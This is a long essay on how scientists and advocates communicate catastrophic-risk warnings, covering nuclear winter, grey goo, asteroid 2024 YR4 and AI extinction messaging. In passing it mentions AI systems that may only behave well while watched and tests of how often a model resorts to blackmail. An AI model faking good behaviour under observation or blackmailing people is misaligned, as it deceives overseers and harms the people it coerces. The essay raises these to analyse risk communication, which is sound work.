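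In the early 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated what smoke and dust from a nuclear war would do to the climate, using models built for volcanic eruptions. *Nuclear Winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983) presented their results in *Science* on 23 December 1983. In many of the wars they simulated, with explosions totalling several thousand megatons, smoke and dust circled the Earth within two weeks. Sunlight could fall to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C.

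"Nuclear Winter: Global Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Explosions" (1983) called its results "necessarily imprecise" because a war could go many ways and some of the physical quantities were not well known. Its one-dimensional model tracked how conditions changed with height but had no winds, seasons or oceans. The paper acknowledged that heat from the oceans would soften the cooling, especially near coasts.

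The public heard about the nuclear winter findings nearly eight weeks before *Science* published them. On 30 October, Sagan (1983) described them in *Nuclear Winter*, an article in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, and wrote that human extinction seemed a real possibility. Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* reports that the next day he told scientists and reporters in Washington he wished it were "only a ghost story". Sagan also admitted doubt in public that October, saying the team might have made "some serious mistake in the calculations", though he wouldn't bet his life on it (The World, 2016).

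Professional publicity and lucky timing helped the announcement. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical article, reports that a publicity firm had been at work since April. It also quotes a publicist's theory that reporters returning from the US invasion of Grenada needed another story because restrictions on coverage had left them little to write about. Three weeks after the announcement, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas.

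The estimates soon became milder. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had used a three-dimensional model with oceans, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the global apocalyptic conclusions now had a "vanishingly low level of probability". People began to talk about a nuclear autumn. Sagan's team disagreed. In *Climate and Smoke* (1990), Turco, Toon and colleagues wrote that the corrections had largely cancelled out and that there had been "relatively minor changes" in the predicted effects. Seitz, a longtime critic, says in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) that better models "dramatically reduced" the cooling.

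Seitz is closer to the truth about how much the estimate changed. The 1983 temperatures implied a drop of about 30 to 40 degrees, while the team's 1990 estimate was an average summer drop of 10 to 20 degrees across the northern mid-latitudes. But a summer 10 degrees colder would still ruin harvests and starve enormous numbers of people, so the revision weakened the case for avoiding a war much less than its size suggests. Later models have again produced severe cooling, and scientists still disagree about how much smoke burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere.

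Critics said that Sagan damaged the science by going to a magazine first. The complaint has some merit, because most scientists and reporters couldn't check the details for eight weeks. However, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, the team had presented the work to almost 100 scientists in April, and *Science* had accepted the paper before the *Parade* article came out. Thompson and Schneider would still have found milder cooling in 1986 even if *Parade* had waited until January.

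Sagan's policy advice probably did more harm than the timing. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) drew an "apparently inescapable conclusion" that governments must cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size, below the level that could trigger a climatic catastrophe. That level was one of the least certain parts of the work. Once Sagan had tied disarmament to it, each correction to the model seemed to favor one political side.

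Sagan also lost credibility in 1991, when he warned that smoke might disrupt farming in South Asia if Kuwait's oil wells were set on fire. Iraqi troops set them on fire, but little of the smoke rose high enough to spread that far, and Sagan later listed the warning among his mistakes. Many people treated the oil fires as a test of nuclear winter, even though nuclear winter depends on much larger fires.

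Supporters think going public was worth it. NTI's *When the People's Astronomer Risked his Reputation* credits the *Parade* article with reaching 10 million Americans and changing the debate about whether anyone could win a nuclear war. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, later said the research had influenced him. But he had other reasons to want fewer missiles, including their cost, so nobody can say how much the warning achieved.

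### Grey goo

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. If each machine takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one machine becomes about 69 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. Drexler calculated that the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they hadn't run out of raw materials long before. He warned that tough replicators could spread too quickly to stop, "at least if we make no preparation". His colleagues called the problem "gray goo", a nickname he repeated in the book.

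The nickname lasted far longer than the conditions. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* featured a swarm of murderous nanobots. In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo would destroy the world. He wrote in 2004 that he had never used the expression and thought such ideas belonged in science fiction. In a published exchange with Drexler in December 2003, the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley said that Drexler and those around him had "scared our children". Smalley thought Drexler's machines were chemically impossible. He had also co-founded a company that made carbon nanotubes, so he had both scientific and commercial reasons to want the public calm.

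In June 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a correction in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that factories could make things molecule by molecule without any machine that copies itself in the wild, so nobody had a practical reason to build one. The press release, reproduced in *Gray Goo Who?* (2004), still called runaway replicators "theoretically possible".

The correction then lost its own qualifiers. According to the release, the myth was that this kind of manufacturing must use dangerous self-replicating machines. University of Toronto Magazine reported that Drexler had dismissed the "grey goo" scenario itself as a myth, and called it "near-impossible". Even the organisations announcing the article differed in tone. The Institute of Physics, its publisher, described Drexler as slaying myths, while Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004)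 described him as calming fears. Treder (2004), in *Grey Goo in Perspective*, stressed that the fear was distracting from more serious risks.

Drexler agreed with Treder. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, a column for a university newspaper, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of grey goo had hampered rational debate and diverted attention from matters such as strategic competition between countries. He had started that talk himself, unlike the critics who now make the same charge against talk of AI extinction.

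Surveys suggest that grey goo had made less of an impression on the public than on people in the field. In a British poll for the Royal Society in January 2004, only 29% of people said they had heard of nanotechnology, and 19% could offer any definition. In an American survey published the same year, Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie found that more than 80% had heard little or nothing about it. About 40% expected more benefits than risks, and 22% expected more risks. Given a list of dangers that included runaway nanorobots, respondents most wanted to avoid losing their privacy to tiny surveillance devices. These surveys can't rule out an effect on officials or funders, who were more likely to have followed the argument.

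### The Torino scale and asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers adopted the Torino scale in 1999 to tell the public how seriously to take a newly discovered asteroid. It runs from 0 (no hazard) to 10 (certain global catastrophe) and combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. But a low rating didn't stop alarming headlines. In September 2003 an asteroid at level 1, with about a one in 909,000 chance of hitting the Earth, led to the headline "Armageddon set for March 21, 2014". At the end of 2004 the much larger asteroid Apophis briefly reached level 4, the top of the range that astronomers called "meriting concern" (levels 2 to 4). Astronomers then found it in older images and ruled out the most likely collision.

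Richard Binzel, who created the Torino scale for asteroid impact risk, said that critics thought it was scaring people, "the opposite of what was intended", according to MIT News. In 2005 astronomers changed the phrase "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers" but did not change the calculations. Under the new wording, Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* explains, the public needs to pay attention only if there is more than a 1% chance of a regionally damaging impact within a decade.

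The next asteroid to pass that threshold was 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile discovered on 27 December 2024. It was about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city but far too small to threaten humanity. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, reports that the estimated chance of an impact in December 2032 began at about 0.05%, passed 1% in late January and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. It fell to 1.5% the next day and 0.004% by 24 February.

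The number rose before it collapsed because the Earth took up a larger share of the asteroid's possible positions as observations narrowed them. If the asteroid could be anywhere along a line a million kilometres long on the day it passes, and the Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide, is on that line, the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%.

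Suppose another night's observations rule out a tenth of the remaining line. There is a 90% chance that the Earth is in the part that's left, and the chance of a hit then rises to about 3.5%. There is a 10% chance that the Earth is in the part the astronomers have ruled out, and then the risk drops to zero. The average of the two outcomes is still 3.2%. On most nights the number will go up a little, but that is no reason to expect a collision, because the occasional collapse makes up for all the small rises. (The real calculation doesn't treat every position as equally likely, but the principle is the same.)

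When the estimated chance of impact peaked, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) told the public that the rise was "an expected result" of knowing the asteroid's orbit better. Two weeks earlier, astronomers briefing a meeting of the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025) had estimated that the chance would probably drop below 0.1% but could climb above 20% in the worst case.

ESA also advised its European partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact means a 99% chance of a miss. NASA chose not to publish a map of the places at risk, because it would leave out all the paths on which the asteroid missed the Earth. An amateur posted a fairly accurate map. A newspaper then redrew it with several countries that weren't on the original, and smaller papers copied the mistake.

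Borzych, who looked at 70 major articles, reports that most coverage was not sensationalist. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from a review that NASA commissioned of its own work and that doesn't describe how Borzych judged the articles. There are also counterexamples. According to The Independent, by February the press regularly described the asteroid as "a city killer or a potential apocalypse". Mediaite's *Relief May Be on the Way* said the odds had "almost doubled", although it also quoted an astronomer who pointed out that this meant a rise from 1% to 2%. As in many stories about AI, reporters often repeated the probability accurately but exaggerated the outcome.

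The speed of the updates also caused problems. Scientific American's *‘City Killer’ Asteroid’s Earth Impact Risk Rises and Falls Again* (2025) needed an editor's note within hours because NASA had halved the record estimate given in the article. In Georgia Tech's *How Do Scientists Calculate the Probability That an Asteroid Could Hit Earth?*, the asteroid researcher Toshi Hirabayashi writes that students and colleagues got accurate information but didn't always understand what it meant. He suggests waiting for more data before announcing a probability, or finding a better measure. Waiting would be difficult because the data are public, and anyone who noticed the delay might suspect a cover-up.

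No study seems to have measured how the public reacted. Wier and McAleavy (2026), in *Preparedness Stakeholder Perception of Near-Earth Object Risk*, note that research on how people perceive asteroid risk is limited, and plan to begin interviews in 2027. The agencies explained the risk openly, but we do not know how many people understood it or whether the false alarm reduced public trust in the agencies.

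### How far the lessons apply to AI

The asteroid warning had several advantages that the other two lacked:

| Warning | Physical model behind the number | Trusted body that issues it | Quick resolution | Speakers with a commercial stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | Yes, with very uncertain inputs | No | No | Few |
| Grey goo | Only for how fast copies multiply | No | No | Some, mostly reassuring |
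| 2024 YR4 | Yes, well tested | Yes | Yes, in two months | Few |
| AI extinction | None that experts accept | No | No | Many, both warning and reassuring |

The physical model matters because it lets people check each other's numbers. On the day the estimated chance of impact for 2024 YR4 peaked, three centres independently calculated it as 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. When Max Tegmark and Dean Ball debated AI, their estimates differed by a factor of more than 900. Nuclear winter is an intermediate case. Its model was crude, but within three years other scientists had corrected it by rerunning the calculation with oceans added. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% can't be rerun and corrected in this way.

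AI also has no equivalent of the asteroid network. The closest is probably the International AI Safety Report, which experts nominated by about 30 countries help write, but it gives no probability of extinction. A new institution couldn't fix this by itself. People can trust ESA's figure partly because it comes from measurements, whereas a committee on AI extinction would mostly average its members' opinions.

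Asteroid warnings can be resolved quickly, and this is the advantage that is hardest to reproduce for AI. It also depends on good instruments. The radar astronomer Lance Benner told Borzych that observations from the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, would probably have taken 2024 YR4 off the risk list early on. The asteroid might then never have made the news. AI researchers can quickly answer narrower questions, such as how often a model resorts to blackmail in a given test, but the warning about superintelligence, like the one about nuclear winter, may never be tested.

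ESA's habit of stating the chance of a miss transfers to AI, but it is less reassuring there. A 90% chance of survival leaves a 10% chance that everyone dies, and most people would rightly want much better odds. The arithmetic of rising probabilities also transfers. If an AI researcher's estimate has gone from 5% to 10% to 20%, that isn't a reason to expect 40% next, because a researcher who already expects to give a higher number next year should give it now.

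Nuclear winter is a better example than the asteroid of what happens when scientists revise a frightening estimate. Sagan's experience suggests that warnings about a danger should be kept separate from any policy that depends on its exact size, because the estimate is likely to change. Campaigners for an AI pause would face a similar problem if they tied the pause to a particular predicted date for superintelligence.

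Commercial interests make AI risk harder to judge than any of these cases. Sagan wanted disarmament and NASA's asteroid office wants more staff, but neither was selling a product that posed the danger. Nanotechnology companies had products to protect, so their reassurance deserved some suspicion. AI companies both warn the public and reassure it. Drexler could also ease the fear he had raised by showing that manufacturers didn't need self-replicating machines. AI companies can't do the same with AI that builds its own successors, because some of them are trying to make it.

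## Whether to warn bluntly or with qualifications, and what keeps qualifications intact

A warning about AI can be very blunt and still keep its qualifiers, but people who give such warnings tend to equate bluntness with a lack of qualifiers when they argue over tone. Some think that anything milder than "everyone could die" misleads the public, while others worry about how listeners will respond to a sentence like that.

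### The case for speaking bluntly

In May 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy for persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. MIRI said it wanted to "shatter" the Overton window rather than shift it, and gave three reasons for rejecting advice to be more diplomatic. First, many other groups were already being diplomatic, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but published a "watered-down version". Second, audiences had grown numb to political manoeuvring. Third, people wouldn't support a step as drastic as a worldwide shutdown unless they heard the full reason for it.

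The last reason seems right, but the claim about private agreement is hard to check. In September 2026 Hubinger and other employees confirmed Coxon's account of what AI company staff fear, but MIRI was talking about unnamed people at other organisations. A mild statement can also be sincere, for example when someone who gives extinction a 2% chance and wants better safety tests says so.

Soares went further in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He argues that a speaker who seems ashamed of a belief teaches listeners to find it shameful. At one dinner, he urged the guests to tell an elected official what they really thought. The boldest remark was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start within three years.

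Soares's main evidence is early praise for the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He admits that few famous strangers replied, that most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, and that no member of Congress who praised the book privately was yet willing to do so publicly. Five out of seven is impressive, but these people were responding to an entire book, which has room for an argument, so their praise is weak evidence about blunt headlines or posts.

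Soares also disagrees with a friend about SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The friend, who helped draft the bill, thought a slightly milder version might have passed, while Soares thought it was already too mild. He asks why its supporters were requesting annual reports if they really believed that everyone might die. He quotes Ted Cruz and JD Vance as treating AI rules as a burden on an ordinary industry, but neither had a vote on a California bill.

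A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans. This supports the friend's view that a milder bill could pass, though Soares could fairly answer that SB 53 is nowhere near enough to prevent extinction. Whether a softer warning works depends on how much the speaker is asking for.

### Blunt and unqualified are different things

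Soares explains in a footnote that by "cowardice" he means what people say, not their tone, and that overconfidence can cause a backlash. He advises people to say what they believe, so a researcher who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 should say that. Leaving out "10%" would misstate the belief just as badly as replacing "extinction" with "serious challenges". Hubinger's reply to Coxon, which gave a probability and a time horizon, was about as blunt as a statement from an AI company employee can be.

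MIRI doesn't always keep its own qualifiers where people will notice them. In its strategy, it proposed putting the "nuance and complexity" into an online reference and leaving it out of the popular book. This is sensible for technical details. But few people who hear "shut it down" would guess that MIRI wants humanity to build smarter-than-human AI one day, once people know how to do so safely, and that it thinks never building it would be "tragic". MIRI says this in a footnote to the strategy.

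Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children instead of extinction, to build support for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They suspect that people already worried about extinction are unusual in being able to face it. Soares's objection to SB 1047 applies here, because voters may become suspicious if they learn that a campaign about jobs is partly about extinction. But Trippenbach and colleagues published their reasoning, and people have good reasons to worry about their jobs.

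### When the simplified version does harm

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described a more specific danger in 2023. If someone tries to persuade a friend that AI could soon be enormously powerful and that building it hastily could be disastrous, the friend may accept the first point, which is easier to grasp, and miss the second. The friend then sets out to help the right company or country build powerful AI first. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen this happen several times but shouldn't give examples.

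Two public statements are possible examples. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence, partly by getting people interested in it, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic, but his account is plausible. Soares quotes Vance, who had recently read *AI 2027*, on whether the government could pause if AI got out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Soares was encouraged that Vance was engaging with the real problem. Karnofsky would probably have noticed how quickly Vance moved from the risk of losing control of AI to the risk of China controlling it.

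Karnofsky also worried about warnings that AI is dangerous without any explanation of how. People who picture the wrong danger may relax too soon. For example, if early systems misbehave in obvious ways and companies train the misbehaviour away, everyone might conclude that the problem is solved, when the systems may only have learned to behave well while someone is watching.

His remedy is to explain more, which is compatible with being blunt. He especially wanted to spread the message that misaligned AI would threaten everyone, including the people who build it. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* conveys this fairly well, because "anyone" includes the listener's own side. "AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons" conveys it less well, because many governments have responded to nuclear weapons by seeking their own.

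Karnofsky preferred repeated conversations to viral posts, for much the same reasons as the fidelity model, and wanted listeners to be able to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument. That aim suits a friend or a minister's adviser, but a speaker with millions of listeners can't talk with each of them, so the short version has to include more of the explanation.

### Missed dates and lost hope

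A speaker who says AI will kill everyone by 2030 will lose credibility if it doesn't. A 2015 experiment on weather warnings gives some idea of how much. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people use overnight forecasts and advice to decide whether to salt roads. People trusted and followed the advice less when it had produced more false alarms, though moderate differences in the false alarm rate had little effect. Those who also saw the probability of freezing followed the advice more and made better decisions.

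This supports giving a number, since a speaker who gives something a 10% chance need not be embarrassed when it doesn't happen. But the participants made many decisions and could learn from the results what a probability meant. People can't learn this way from an extinction forecast, so in 2037 some will count "10% by 2036" as a failed prophecy, whatever the speaker said.

Critics of blunt warnings also fear that such warnings cause despair. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on frightening messages. The messages generally worked, worked better when they told people what they could do, and didn't backfire under any condition the team examined. Most of the research concerned dangers that one person can reduce alone, such as those addressed by quitting smoking or getting vaccinated. Nobody can reduce the danger from superintelligence alone, so the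 result may not fully carry over. Still, it suggests that a speaker worried about despair should try giving listeners something useful to do before removing anything frightening.

### The criminal case against Daniel Moreno-Gama

The fear that warnings could lead to violence became more concrete in April 2026. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn affidavit, alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas and threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring San Francisco homes at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April. Both belonged to the head of an AI company, whom the affidavit doesn't name but news reports identify as Sam Altman. The fire burned the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. At about 5 a.m., according to the affidavit, Moreno-Gama struck the glass doors of the company's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn it down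 and kill anyone inside.

Police arrested Moreno-Gama and found kerosene, incendiary devices and a three-part document. Villalobos alleges that in the first part Moreno-Gama said he had killed or tried to kill the company's head, said he had to "lead by example" if he was going to advocate killing, and listed names and addresses of people who run or invest in AI companies. The second part was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to the victim.

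Moreno-Gama, who was 20, faces two federal charges, which carry maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years. He also faces state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* reports that he denied the state charges in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed a mental health crisis and said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* quotes Ward accusing prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case" into an attempted murder case. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that in July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

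Retellings of the case lost some qualifiers too. In the Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), US Attorney Craig Missakian says prosecutors will treat the attack as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) quotes him without the "if". The two quotations also differ slightly elsewhere, so Missakian may have dropped the "if" himself while speaking. The full headline of Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) calls the accused an "AI doomer", a label that people also apply to researchers who want more safety tests.

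If the allegations about the document are true, Moreno-Gama believed that AI threatened humanity with extinction. That doesn't show that the belief caused the attack, let alone that someone's choice of words did. The affidavit doesn't mention any book, article or speech that influenced him. PauseAI, a campaign group, said he had no role in it but had posted about 34 messages on its Discord forum. None contained an explicit call to violence, although the group had flagged one as "ambiguous". In a Quinnipiac poll five months later, nearly three quarters of Americans said they were concerned about AI threatening human survival, and very few people with that concern have attacked anyone.

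One case can't show whether blunt warnings make violence more likely, but speakers can guard against that possibility while still saying what they believe. After the attack, the head of the Future of Life Institute said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" while asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric".

Qualifiers matter especially when a speaker mentions force. In his 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to enforce an international ban by destroying a rogue data centre in an airstrike. If a retelling leaves out the governments and the ban, the proposal sounds like a call for individuals to bomb data centres.

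### Wording that survives

Speakers can protect a condition by putting it in the shortest sentence that people are likely to quote. Adams and colleagues found that news stories were far more likely to keep a cautious main claim than a separate sentence of caution. For example, anyone who repeats the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also repeats its "if". Their condition about current techniques is inside the book, so it is much easier to lose.

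Pairing a number with words also helps, as Budescu and colleagues found when they tested the climate panel's terms in 24 countries. But for AI risk, "unlikely (10%)" fairly describes the chance and yet sounds like advice not to worry. "A 10% chance, far higher than we should accept" separates the estimate from the speaker's opinion of it.

A warning should state the outcome and date in words that are hard to misread. One blogger shortened Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", so "by 2036" would have been safer. "Kills everyone" is clearer than "existential catastrophe", which also covers futures where people survive but permanently lose control. Speakers who mean the broader outcome need to say so, even though it takes more words.

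None of this research tested warnings about AI. An experiment could randomly assign people to see different versions of one AI claim, then ask them a day later what the speaker had said. This would be cheap and much more useful than another poll on whether people are worried.

### Institutions that can speak for a divided field

An individual can state only one view clearly, so institutions have to describe the range of views. The first International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025, did this well on loss of control. It said that some experts think such an outcome implausible, some think it likely, and others think it only modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. This shows readers that a middle group exists. However, "modestly likely" could cover a wide range of probabilities, and nobody seems to have measured whether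 the report changed what the public understands.

Expert forecasting panels give probabilities for a defined outcome by a set date. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-range questions. The median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The groups then argued for months, with rewards for persuading each other, but their estimates hardly converged.

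A panel like this also makes nearer-term forecasts that can be checked. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that standard, so both groups had badly underestimated progress. This doesn't mean their extinction forecasts are wrong, but it is a reason to be wary of the 0.38% figure. Newspapers should print both medians, because either one alone would make the field look more settled than it is.

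Science media centres help reporters closer to the deadline. The first, founded in London in 2002, sends them comments from several scientists when a story breaks, as it did when the one-sentence extinction statement came out in 2023. A busy reporter can then easily include a qualified view. Since reporters copy so much from press releases, these comments probably affect coverage, but they also give the centre influence over which experts the public hears. A centre that covered AI would need to disclose how it chose its experts and who funded it, as newsrooms with Tarbell fellows should.

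### Notes and feeds that reward agreement

On X, Community Notes lets users add context to a misleading post. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. The version that X first published predicts each person's rating like this:

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on the main line of disagreement. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's appeal across that line and had to reach about 0.40.

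Suppose μ is 0.2 and two equally generous raters sit at +1 and −1. If one rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, the equation gives an fₙ of 0.5 and an iₙ of only 0.3, so the note stays hidden. If both rate it 1, fₙ is zero, iₙ is 0.8 and the note appears. (The real software makes further adjustments.)

In 2025 Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found that once a Community Note appeared on an X post, it cut further reposts by nearly half. Over the post's whole life the reduction was only about an eighth, because much of the sharing had already happened. A note could usefully restore a condition that was left out of a post about AI killing everyone by 2030. But X users probably divide more along left-right lines than between doomers and accelerationists, so a note that both left and right find helpful may still be unfair to one side of the AI debate.

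Platforms could apply the same idea to whole feeds by promoting posts that people from opposing groups like. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X suggests that reordering a feed can make its users slightly less hostile, though their software demoted hostile posts and didn't promote posts that both sides liked. This approach would work less well when the truth is unpopular. A carefully qualified 10% chance of extinction might annoy both camps and rank below a statement that AI should be safe, which nearly everyone can agree with. Platforms could instead test whether users who see a post can correctly say what it claimed, and rank posts partly by that.

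### One claim at four lengths

Suppose a researcher holds this view:

> If companies build superintelligence by 2040 with methods like today's, I think there is about a 10% chance that it kills everyone by 2050. That is my judgement, and I can't derive it from anything. Colleagues I respect would say anything from under 1% to over 50%. If governments made companies pass independent safety tests before each large training run, I would say 3%. I am not talking about any system on sale today.

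A press officer with room for 40 words could write:

> If companies build superintelligence by 2040 with methods like today's, there is about a 10% chance that it kills everyone by 2050. This is one researcher's judgement, and other researchers' estimates differ widely. Compulsory safety tests could cut the risk a lot.

An editor might use the headline "Superintelligence, if built, has '10% chance' of killing everyone by 2050". A five-word version could be "Build superintelligence, maybe everyone dies".

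| Part of the claim | Paragraph | Headline | Five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition: built by 2040 with methods like today's | Kept | "if built" | "Build" |
| Probability: about 10% | Kept | Kept | "maybe" |
| Outcome: everyone dies | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Date: by 2050 | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Confidence: a judgement that colleagues dispute | Kept, without their range | Hinted at by quotation marks | Lost |
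| Effect of safety tests: down to 3% | "a lot" | Lost | Lost |
| Excludes today's systems | Implied | Implied | Implied |

The headline is as frightening as most of those about Coxon, but it keeps the probability, outcome, date and part of the condition. Its most serious omission is the effect of safety tests, from which readers might have learned what to ask their governments for. An editor could include that by dropping the date: "Safety tests could cut '10%' risk of superintelligence killing everyone".

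The choice is harder in the five-word version. "Superintelligence: 10% chance everyone dies" keeps the number but drops "build", the only word that shows the danger depends on what people do. The researcher should probably keep "build" and leave the number for the headline.
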